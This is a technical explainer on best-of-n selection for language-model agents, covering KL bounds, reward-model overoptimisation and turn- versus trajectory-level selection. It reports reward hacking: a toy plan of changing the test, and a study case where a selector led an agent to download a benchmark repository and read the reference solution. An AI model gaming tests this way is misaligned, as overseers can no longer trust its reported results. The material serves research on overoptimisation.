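The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies each plan's probability, weighted by how often the agent executes that plan after selection. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

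A standard formula gives its value when every reply is so improbable that the same one never comes up twice. Suppose a reply scores higher than a fraction u of what the generator produces. Best-of-n multiplies its probability by about n × uⁿ⁻¹. With eight draws, a reply at the median becomes 16 times less likely, while replies above roughly the 74th percentile become more likely. The average of log u over the selected replies is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the multiplier is

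log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had used it as if it were exact. Their example is a generator with two equally likely outputs. When n is large, best-of-n nearly always returns the preferred output, raising its probability from one half to nearly one. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

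The formula overstates the divergence because it treats every draw as a different option. If six of the toy agent's eight draws are plan A, choosing among those six doesn't change which plan is selected. The agent's true divergence is 0.51 nats with eight draws and 3.90 nats with a thousand.

For exact texts, the formula is usually close. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely text. If δ were no more than two in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 would be at most 0.004 nats. For actions, the formula can be far too high, because thousands of texts may lead to the same command. A selector that scored texts only on politeness could shift the distribution of texts by 1.20 nats and leave the distribution of actions unchanged.

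A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that rare plans stay rare, because the divergence is an average over all plans. A training method whose only constraint is a divergence of at most 1.20 nats could raise the toy agent's plan E from 0.1% to about 26%. Best-of-8 has the same divergence limit but can't raise E above 0.8%. An engineer worried about one rare plan should therefore rely on the n-fold bound.

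Extra draws also bring diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n reply outscores a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting each tie as half a win. This limit is 89% for eight draws and 99.9% for a thousand. The selector's own scores determine these wins, so the result doesn't show whether the replies are really better.

### Overoptimisation

Suppose only plan A does what the user wants. With the selector in the table, the chance that the agent executes plan A rises from 60% with one draw to a peak of 99.14% with seven, then falls. With 511 or more draws, the agent does worse than it would without selection.

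This is *overoptimisation*, which means pursuing a score so hard that true quality falls. It is a worse problem than the winner's curse, in which the winner's score overstates its quality but the winner may still be the best candidate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements in language models. They studied *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer and can then be used to select replies. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these to select among replies from GPT-3-era models.

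As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was close to

true score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The researchers chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. According to the formula, the gain vanishes at four times the divergence of the peak. If the true score peaked at n = 8, it would be back where it started by about n = 335.

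Larger reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they did little better than chance.

### Why quality can fall

Random error in the scores isn't enough to make quality fall as more candidates are drawn. Gao and colleagues point out that if true quality and the scoring error are independent and both follow normal distributions, a higher score always means higher expected quality. With more draws, expected quality then rises less than the scores do, but it doesn't fall. Quality can fall only if the highest scores go disproportionately to bad candidates.

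Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a simple condition for this. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with correct answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers varying more. A few draws then favour correct answers because of their higher average. With many draws, the extremes decide, and the more variable wrong answers win. The crossover comes at roughly

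n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000.

The formula leaves out how common correct answers are and gives the crossover rather than the best n, so it isn't precise enough to set n. But it shows why a selector that is right on average can still fail. An engineer can check for this by comparing how widely scores vary among correct and incorrect candidates, as well as the averages.

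More training data for the reward model delays the fall, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the choice as picking from independent, normally distributed rewards using a limited set of comparisons. The largest achievable gain in their model is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, treating a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the true rewards. The best gain over all values of n closely followed √log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase in data that raises √log M by only 40%. For their smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

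### A robot that executes its choices

Most of these experiments involve selecting among written answers, but *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that acts. At each decision, a model controlling a simulated robot arm proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, such as making the arm respond too strongly, while the robot itself acted in an accurate simulation.

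Across 60 tasks, selection still helped on average. With the flawed simulators, moving from one candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. The flawed simulators therefore produced about half of the accurate simulator's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

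In some groups of tasks, sampling more candidates made results worse. On the hardest tasks near people, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups because they showed the effect, so the groups aren't typical.

Discarding every candidate that the simulator predicts will be unsafe does not prevent all unsafe selections. With this filter applied to saved decisions from the simulator with errors in object positions, the selected action was still unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that all these actions would be safe, so no rule based on its predictions alone could have removed them.

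### Coverage and a pessimistic alternative

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad this can get in general. They assume that rewards lie in a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and that the reward model's average squared error on the generator's own replies is ε². They then compare best-of-n with some better way of replying to the same prompt. The shortfall in expected reward is at most about

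C × log(1/ε²) / n + √(n × ε²)

C measures *coverage*, which is how well the generator's probabilities cover the better replies, and a lower C means better coverage. If the better way is always to execute one plan, C is 1 divided by that plan's probability, or about 1.7 for the toy agent's plan A and 53 for plan D. The part of the bound that contains C falls as n grows, because good plans are more likely to appear among the candidates.

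The other part rises with n. A scoring error on a rare plan barely affects the average error over the generator's replies, but by the n-fold bound, selection can make that plan n times as common. Suppose the toy agent's selector scores every plan correctly except E, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Then ε² is 0.001, and the rising part is 0.09 for eight draws and 1 for a thousand, which is the entire range of the reward. These are worst-case limits, and the toy agent loses much less than 0.09 with eight draws.

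Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases, even the best n leaves a shortfall on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas another method can reduce it to the order of ε. For an ε of 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 compared with 0.001, ignoring coverage and constants.

Their alternative, called InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each reply's probability by

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method never returns a reply that scores below λ. Above λ, the multiplier grows only in proportion to the extra score, so a rare reply can't take over just by scoring slightly higher than a common one.

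Suppose the toy agent's scores are 1 for E, 0.9 for A, 0.5 for C, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for D. With β = 0.2, λ is 0.57, and the method executes A 99.8% of the time and E 0.2%. Once the scaffold draws enough candidates, drawing more barely changes these figures, whereas best-of-1,000 would execute E 63% of the time.

The scaffold estimates λ from the scores of a batch of candidates and accepts or rejects candidates at random, with those that have higher multipliers more likely to be accepted. The guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, but the best β depends on ε and C, which engineers seldom know.

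In the experiments, pessimism did better than best-of-n mainly when the reward model was weak. With Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% when it used the weakest of four reward models, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because it used its best β while best-of-n used a fixed and very large n.

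### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-n* is simpler. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(k × score). When k is zero, every candidate has an equal chance. As k grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Suppose the toy agent draws seven copies of A and one of E, with the scores above. Ordinary best-of-8 always executes E, while soft selection with k = 10 executes it 28% of the time. Some scaffolds remove duplicates first so that they score each plan only once. Here, that would leave one copy of A and raise E's chance under soft selection to 73%, because it discards the evidence that A is a common plan. Removing duplicates makes no difference to ordinary best-of-n.

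Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this method for scores that have been *calibrated*, meaning rescaled so that the generator's replies are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They prove that the KL divergence from the generator is at most

log(n / (1 + (n − 1) × e⁻ᵏ))

which stays below k however large n becomes. An engineer can therefore limit the overall drift with k and still draw many candidates. For ordinary best-of-n, this bound becomes log n, which is looser than the one that Beirami and colleagues proved.

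Aminian and colleagues also derive limits on the shortfall in true reward. When the reward model has errors, some value of k can give soft selection a better limit than ordinary best-of-n, but ordinary best-of-n has the better limit when the reward model is error-free. A better limit doesn't prove better performance. In their experiment, they selected among a 1-billion-parameter model's replies to prompts that probe for harmful answers, and a language model judged how harmless the selected replies were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the damage. The effect was small, with harmlessness scores staying between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

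Soft selection also gave Khattar and colleagues modest gains with the robot. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With errors in object positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Each figure is the best result from the few values of k that they tried, and the best k differed between the three kinds of error.

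### Is best-of-n really suboptimal?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success and reward-model error differently. They measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the selected reply is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator, instead of by expected reward. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two typical replies is better. Developers usually train reward models on such comparisons, so this error is closer to what they can observe.

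Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. Pessimism as Huang and colleagues define it can do much worse. Best-of-n still overoptimises when n is too large, because the shortfall from scoring errors grows roughly in proportion to n.

The two papers are consistent. The cases where best-of-n looks bad in expected reward involve rare replies with unusually high rewards, and win rate ignores the size of a win. When every result is either right or wrong, as in many coding tasks with pass-or-fail tests, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

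Win rate is a poor measure for an agent that can do serious damage, because deleting a customer's database and leaving a spelling mistake in a comment each count as one lost comparison. If some mistakes do far more harm than others, the results for expected reward are more relevant.

Sriraman and Block also propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the candidates by score, a rule that doesn't deteriorate as n grows. Even with unlimited draws, no plan becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw. This is essentially a quantilizer, an older proposal from AI safety research. With M = 8 and a thousand draws, the toy agent would pick at random from its top 125 candidates, executing A about 99.2% of the time and E about 0.8%.

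Ordinary best-of-8 gives almost the same odds, and an eightfold cap, with eight draws instead of a thousand. Choosing at random from the top candidates is worth adding only if the scaffold has to draw more than eight for some other reason.

### Finding a good n

All of these methods have a setting (n, β, k or M) that depends on how wrong the selector is, so an engineer has to measure it. For best-of-n, one large batch per task is enough to test every smaller n. Suppose the batch contains N candidates and someone has established the true quality of each. If i − 1 candidates score below a given one, that candidate would win in a random subset of n with probability

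(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n)

With 100 candidates and n = 8, the top scorer has a weight of 8%, the next has 7.4%, and the weights keep falling down the ranking. Averaging the candidates' true quality with these weights estimates what best-of-8 would achieve. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used this method, which gives much steadier estimates than repeatedly drawing new sets of eight.

The best n for a whole benchmark may be wrong for a particular task, since the selector's errors differ from task to task. Yano and colleagues propose estimating the crossover for each task from the scores alone. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assume that the higher one belongs to the correct answers. That assumption is false on a task where the selector systematically scores wrong answers higher, and the method could then lead to more draws when they do the most harm.

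## Selecting at every turn or only among finished attempts

An agent makes dozens of choices during a task, so its designer has to decide when to apply best-of-n. In *turn-level selection*, the generator samples n actions at every step, and the selector picks one for the scaffold to execute. In *trajectory-level selection*, the agent makes n separate attempts at the whole task, and the selector picks one finished attempt to keep.

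With n = 8 and a ten-step task, both methods generate 80 actions. Turn-level selection executes ten of them in one environment. Trajectory-level selection executes all 80 in eight copies of the environment and keeps one of the eight attempts.

Running every attempt to the end gives the selector better evidence, because it can inspect finished work instead of predicting what an action will do. But rejected attempts also have effects, and not all of them can be undone. If the toy agent changes the test in one of eight disposable containers, deleting the container undoes the damage, but if it emails a customer in each attempt, the customer still gets eight emails.

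Copies of the environment aren't always available. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own computer usually has only that computer. Saving and restoring a single environment can also be difficult. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain that a coding agent's background processes may not survive a save and restore, and that repeating the same commands in a fresh container may lead to a different state. Turn-level selection avoids this problem because it never returns to an earlier state, and trajectory-level selection does so because it starts each attempt afresh.

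### How selection compounds

Suppose a plan needs ten particular steps, and the generator proposes each one with probability 0.1 when its turn comes. A single attempt follows the plan with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that any of eight attempts follows it is at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even a perfect selector would almost never have such an attempt to choose.

With eight candidates per turn, the probability that at least one is the needed step is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the selector always picks that step when it is available, the agent completes the plan with probability (1 − 0.9⁸)¹⁰, about 0.36%, which is roughly 36 million times the chance in a single attempt.

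The difference arises because all eight candidates at each turn continue from steps that were all correct. When the selector chooses only among finished attempts, one attempt may get the first step right and another the second, but the selector can't combine them.

The table gives the chance of completing a ten-step plan for three values of the per-step probability, assuming a perfect selector and no way to recover from a wrong step.

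| Probability of each step | One attempt | Best of 8 attempts | Best of 8 at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 96.2% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 59.7% | 99.997% |

The general limits follow from the n-fold bound on a single choice. Let P be the probability that one ordinary attempt produces a particular trajectory of T steps. Trajectory-level selection makes one choice among n attempts, so

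chance of keeping that trajectory ≤ n × P

Turn-level selection makes T choices, and each can make the next action at most n times as likely as the generator made it. Selection doesn't change how the environment responds to a given action. Multiplying the steps together gives

chance of executing that trajectory ≤ nᵀ × P

For eight candidates and ten steps, the limit is a factor of about a billion when selecting at every turn, compared with eight when selecting only among finished attempts. The example with step probabilities of 0.1 stays below the higher limit because several of the eight candidates can be the same step.

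The KL divergence also grows, but at most in proportion to the number of choices. Beirami and colleagues prove that if a selector keeps the highest-scoring of n candidate blocks each time, the divergence from the generator is at most the expected number of choices multiplied by the limit for a single best-of-n choice. Their proof is for text, but the same argument works for an agent's actions. With eight candidates per choice, the limit is 1.20 nats for one choice and 12.0 nats for ten.

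Turn-level selection has this advantage only for plans, harmful or useful, that need several unlikely steps. Plan E (change the test) needs only one. Suppose the toy agent works for 40 turns and has a 0.1% chance of proposing E at each. A single attempt then includes E 3.9% of the time. If the selector picks E whenever it can, sampling eight candidates per turn raises this to 27%, and so does sampling eight whole attempts, because both methods give the generator 320 chances to propose E.

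The selector's mistakes also compound. If it picks the needed step only 90% of the time when that step is available, the 0.36% in the example falls to 0.13%. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Moitra, Risteski and Foster (2025) warn that small errors in scoring partial texts can grow into complete failures as generation continues. They propose backtracking at random, which an agent can do only if it can undo its steps.

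### When turn-level selection helps

Bhandari and colleagues derive a condition for turn-level selection to improve on the generator. They value an action by the chance of success if the generator alone finished the task from there. At each turn, let g be how much the best of the n candidates is expected to exceed the generator's average action, and let ε be how much the agent is expected to lose because the selector doesn't always pick the best. Selection helps if

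average of g > average of ε

over the situations that the agent reaches while using selection.

Suppose half of the generator's actions lead to success 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The average success rate is 50% for a single candidate and 55% for the better of two, so g is 5 percentage points. A selector that picks at random loses all 5 points. If all the candidates are equally good, both g and ε are zero, and the agent has spent compute on a comparison that could not help.

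### Results on 89 command-line tasks

Bhandari and colleagues then tested turn-level selection on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used two generators, K2-Horizon-375B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, in the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The selector was either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both better at these tasks than the generators. At every turn, the selector saw the whole history and all the candidate commands, but not the generator's reasoning, and returned the number of the command it judged most likely to make real progress.

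Each agent attempted every task four times. The pass rates below combine the results for the two selectors, with a range where the selectors differed.

| Generator | Candidates per turn | Attempts passed | Average turns | Tokens written, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
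| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

Doubling the candidates from four to eight did not help K2-Horizon, though it passed only nine fewer attempts out of 712. For Qwen, the benefit depended on the selector. Passes rose from 189 to 207 out of 356 with Kimi-K3 as the selector, but went from 187 to 186 with DeepSeek.

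Selection mainly helped K2-Horizon finish more attempts, while it made Qwen's submissions more accurate. With four candidates, the share of K2-Horizon's attempts that ended without a submission fell from 6.4% to 2.5%, and the share of its submissions that were correct rose only from 78% to 80%. Some of the unfinished attempts had ended because the test environment failed, so not all of the drop reflects better choices. About 51% of Qwen's submissions were correct without selection, 58% with four candidates and 61% with eight.

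Selection used substantially more computation, even though the agents took 40% to 50% fewer turns. When Qwen was the generator, the selector alone wrote 89,000 to 125,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 50,000 for the entire agent without selection. The token counts in the table cover only what the models wrote, and the selector also had to read the history at every turn. Kimi-K3 passes about 88% of these tasks by itself in public tests with another scaffold, so, like GPT-5.6 Sol in the Mid-Harness experiments, it might be more useful as the generator. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach.

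### What the selectors preferred

To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers compared each selected command with a random choice from the same list. The selectors were more likely than chance to choose commands that edited a file, ran a test or installed a package, and less likely to choose ones that only read or inspected something. They were also more likely to choose long commands that combined several operations, which partly explains the lower number of turns.

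These preferences usually helped. On 36 of the harder tasks, a language model checked whole attempts for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. By its count, K2-Horizon got stuck repeating failed actions in 24% of attempts without selection and about 8 to 10% with it. Qwen's rate fell from 42% to about 24 to 26%. With selection, even failed attempts contained fewer kinds of bad behaviour on average. However, the checker was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two selectors, so its results may be biased towards the behaviour that selector preferred.

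One published list shows how a preference for doing things can go wrong. The task was to merge user data from three files and write a report of any conflicts, with the values labelled `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. At turn 4, after reading the files, Qwen proposed eight commands:

| Candidates | What the command would do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Write a script with the correct labels and run it |
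| 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 | Write a script with the correct labels without running it |
| 2 | Write a script with the labels `a`, `b` and `c` and run it |
| 6 | Write a broken script |

Kimi-K3 selected candidate 2. Its stated reason was that this command would write and test the script in one step, whereas candidate 0 would crash and the others wouldn't run anything. It didn't mention the labels.

Candidate 2 crashed as well. The agent fixed the crash on the next turn and then checked the report against its own incorrect labels, so the check passed. At turn 7, Kimi-K3 chose the only candidate that submitted the work, and the benchmark's test failed because it couldn't find `source_a`.

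Six of the eight candidates had the correct labels, and the agent without selection passed this task all four times. A random choice from the list would therefore probably have been better. After the agent executed candidate 2, its history contained the wrong labels, and its later check relied on them.

In another example, the unusual candidate was the right one. K2-Horizon had to write a C program that behaved the same as a compiled one. By turn 47, it had worked out the algorithm, but six of its eight candidates would have continued the analysis. Only one began writing the required program. Kimi-K3 selected it, and the attempt passed after 84 turns. None of the four attempts without selection wrote the required file, and one ran out of context at turn 170.

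### Did selection encourage cheating?

A selector that rewards visible progress might favour shortcuts, such as editing the tests or looking up the answer. Bhandari and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash examine all 2,300 passing attempts, with access to the task files, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt. It labelled 17 as reward hacking, 4 of the 430 passes without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7%). No combination of generator, selector and number of candidates had a rate significantly different from its baseline.

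This is good evidence that cheating doesn't explain the higher pass rates, but weaker evidence that selection leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. With only four baseline cases, the data can't rule out a doubling. The check also omitted failed attempts, so it would have missed an agent that tried to cheat and failed.

In one of the 13 cases, the selector steered the agent towards the answer. The task was ambiguous, and at turn 21 the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it picked commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Turn-level selection can compound harmful choices in this way, because each command ran only after the selector picked it.

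### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Zainullina and colleagues compared the two methods using a Qwen2.5-72B model they had fine-tuned for software tasks. The selector, a model trained on 80,000 successful and failed attempts, estimated the chance of success after an action. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 22.8% without selection, 32.4% with turn-level selection, 37.6% when the selector chose among ten finished attempts, and 44.1% with both methods.

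The methods combined well because turn-level selection improves each attempt, while trajectory-level selection uses the variation that remains between attempts. With GPT-4o as the generator, turn-level selection raised the result from 22.0% to 29.2%, selecting among five attempts raised it to 34.0%, and using both raised it to 40.0%.

In a newer comparison with equal numbers of candidates, *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3.5 models on six benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose either among three actions at each step or among up to three finished attempts. Averaged over the benchmarks, the two methods scored almost the same. The smallest model averaged 28.5 without selection, 35.1 with turn-level selection and 33.7 with trajectory-level selection. The largest averaged 42.2, 45.4 and 45.6.

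The better method differed by benchmark, which the averages do not show. On both web-search benchmarks and on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues, selecting among finished attempts was better for all three models. On two benchmarks that require the agent to build a whole code repository from scratch, selecting at every turn was better in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On one of these two, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 when selecting at every turn and 32.5 when selecting among finished attempts.

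A possible explanation is that building a repository needs a long run of good steps, so compounding matters more. In web search, it is hard to predict which query will be useful but easier to compare three finished answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Their own method, EditAct, did better than either kind of selection, averaging 48.8 with the largest model. A separately trained model evaluates each proposed step and writes a replacement if the step looks unproductive. The agent can then execute an action that its generator would hardly ever propose, so the n-fold bound doesn't apply. The separate model's replacements seem to be important. When the generator had to write the new proposal instead, the largest model scored 36.2 on one of the web-search benchmarks, compared with 48.1 for EditAct and 40.9 with no intervention.

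### Selecting at only a few turns

Many steps, such as opening the file named in a bug report, don't require comparing candidate actions. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide when to compare candidates. It first scores the action that the generator proposes. If the score is high enough, the scaffold executes the action. Otherwise the generator proposes alternatives, the small model scores them too, and the scaffold executes the highest-scoring one.

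To train this model, the researchers collected about 6,000 steps from successful attempts and had weaker and stronger models propose different actions at each step. They executed the proposed actions, and GPT-5.6 scored them. The small model learned to predict these scores without seeing the results of the actions.

The table compares the methods on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Trajectory-level selection used three attempts, and turn-level selection used three candidates per turn. In both, the generator also acted as the selector.

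| Selection method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Among finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| At every turn | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| At selected turns, by SWE-VERIFIER | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

SWE-VERIFIER compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. The accuracy gains are under two percentage points, not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the cost saving is the more reliable result. That saving is slightly overstated because the costs treat the small model as free.

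Turn-level selection had no effect here, although it clearly helped in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. The most likely reason is that their selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were stronger than the generators they guided, whereas here MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged their own proposals. Gains were also much larger with a stronger judge in the Mid-Harness experiments.

A simple calculation shows why comparing at every turn is expensive. Suppose reading the history makes up 80% of an agent's normal cost and writing makes up 20%, and that reading the same text again costs a fifth of the normal price. Three candidates per turn then cost

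0.8 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.72

times as much as one. If the same model judges them, it has to read the history (0.8) and write its reasoning (say 0.4), for a total of 2.92. The agent would need to finish in 66% fewer turns to break even. In the runs that Zou and colleagues report in the table above, selecting at every turn shortened attempts by only 17% with MiniMax-M2.7 and 19% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

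The choice of turns at which to select seems to matter more than the number of turns. In a preliminary study with five candidates, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 76.6% of tasks when it compared alternatives only in the closing phase of an attempt, which made up about 4% of steps. It solved 75.0% when it compared them at every fifth step. Each figure comes from a single run and the gap is only eight tasks, so the result merely suggests trying the closing phase first.

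The study also found that asking a model for varied proposals can make it perform worse. MiniMax-M2.7 solved only about 70% of tasks when it was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it had to supply different alternatives. Its attempts became shorter, and they differed most from its usual ones around the point where it normally moves from exploring the problem to fixing it. Choosing well among the proposals didn't make up for this change in the model's behavior.

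Selecting at fewer turns also limits how much the agent's behavior can differ from its generator's. If the scaffold chooses among n candidates at each of m turns fixed in advance, selection can make a trajectory at most nᵐ times as likely as it would be under the generator alone. With eight candidates at two turns out of fifty, the limit is 64, compared with 8⁵⁰ if the scaffold selects at every turn.

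### Teams as attempts

An attempt can come from several agents working together. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let small groups of agents share notes on a forum while each worked in its own environment. A program scored every submission and kept the best one across all teams.

The researchers used Qwen3.8-27B on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors and formalising a mathematical proof. Each agent had 12 hours. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The best team of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, by 8% to 30%.

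A short formula explains most of this. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts

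- best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The teams' higher average more than makes up for the small loss from having fewer attempts to choose from. A team of 100 has only one attempt, and large teams also tend to converge on one approach.

On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win. It did worse when many attempts failed outright or reached the maximum score. The evidence for teams is weaker than the budget of 100 agents suggests, because the researchers ran only 10 or 11 teams of ten per task.

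Sharing notes changes each agent's proposal distribution, because the other agents' discoveries enter its prompt. An approach that one agent would rarely find alone can become common within a team. Selecting among ten teams can make a result at most ten times as likely as it is for one team, but one team may already be far more likely to produce it than an agent working alone.

### Which method to use

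Trajectory-level selection is the natural starting point when attempts can run in disposable copies and a reliable test can score the results. The selector judges real outcomes, and attempts can run in parallel. Wang and colleagues' results suggest trying small teams when single agents rarely succeed, but those results depend on an automatic scorer, without which picking the best team is a separate problem.

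Turn-level selection is more suitable when the agent has only one environment, or when a task needs so many good steps that whole attempts almost never succeed. It is worth the extra computation mainly when the selector judges the next step better than the generator does. If the environment can be rebuilt at a point in a saved history, an engineer can test this by having the generator finish the task from the selected action and from a randomly chosen candidate, then comparing the results.

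If the selector is no stronger than the generator, selecting at a few important turns is a better first experiment than selecting at every turn. The turn before submission is a sensible place to start, because the agent can still correct its work. The selector should compare that work with the original task description, since the agent's own checks may repeat its mistakes, as they did with the data labels.

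## Searching over partial plans with Tree of Thoughts

Turn-level selection keeps one action at each step and permanently discards the alternatives. A tree search keeps several partial plans, extends each of them, and can abandon one that looked best a step earlier. *Tree of Thoughts* implements this search with a single language model that both proposes and scores the plans. A "thought" here is one piece of a plan, unlike the free-text reasoning that a ReAct agent writes before an action.

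### Four design decisions

The designer first decides how large a thought is. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising versions, but large enough to judge. A whole book is too large to write well in one go, and a single token is usually too small to judge. In the paper's three tasks, a thought is a word or two in a crossword, a line of arithmetic, or a short plan for a piece of writing.

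The next decision is how to generate thoughts. *Tree of Thoughts* recommends sampling long thoughts, such as paragraphs, independently, because two samples are rarely alike. For short thoughts, it recommends asking the model for a list in one reply, because independent samples would often repeat each other.

The model then evaluates the partial plans. It can rate each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", after a few quick attempts to finish it. It can also compare all the plans in one prompt and vote for the best, which suits tasks where a single plan is hard to rate on its own. In the writing task, GPT-4 generated five plans, voted on them five times, wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. In blind comparisons, some of the paper's authors preferred the result to a passage written from a single plan in 41 of 100 cases, and preferred the single-plan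 passage in 21. Repeatedly revising a directly written passage also improved coherence, raising its average score from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the tree's 7.56.

Finally, the designer chooses the search order. *Breadth-first search* extends each surviving plan by one thought, keeps the best few, and repeats. *Depth-first search* follows the most promising plan until it is complete or its score falls below a threshold, then returns to the previous branching point and tries the next option.

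### Counting the plans

Breadth-first search has three settings: the number of thoughts generated from each partial plan (k), the number of plans kept at each level (b, the *beam width*) and the number of levels (T). It works as follows:

1. Start with the problem and an empty plan.
2. Generate k next thoughts for every plan in the beam.
3. Score all the extended plans.
4. Keep the b best and discard the rest.
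5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plans are T thoughts long, then write the answer from the best one.

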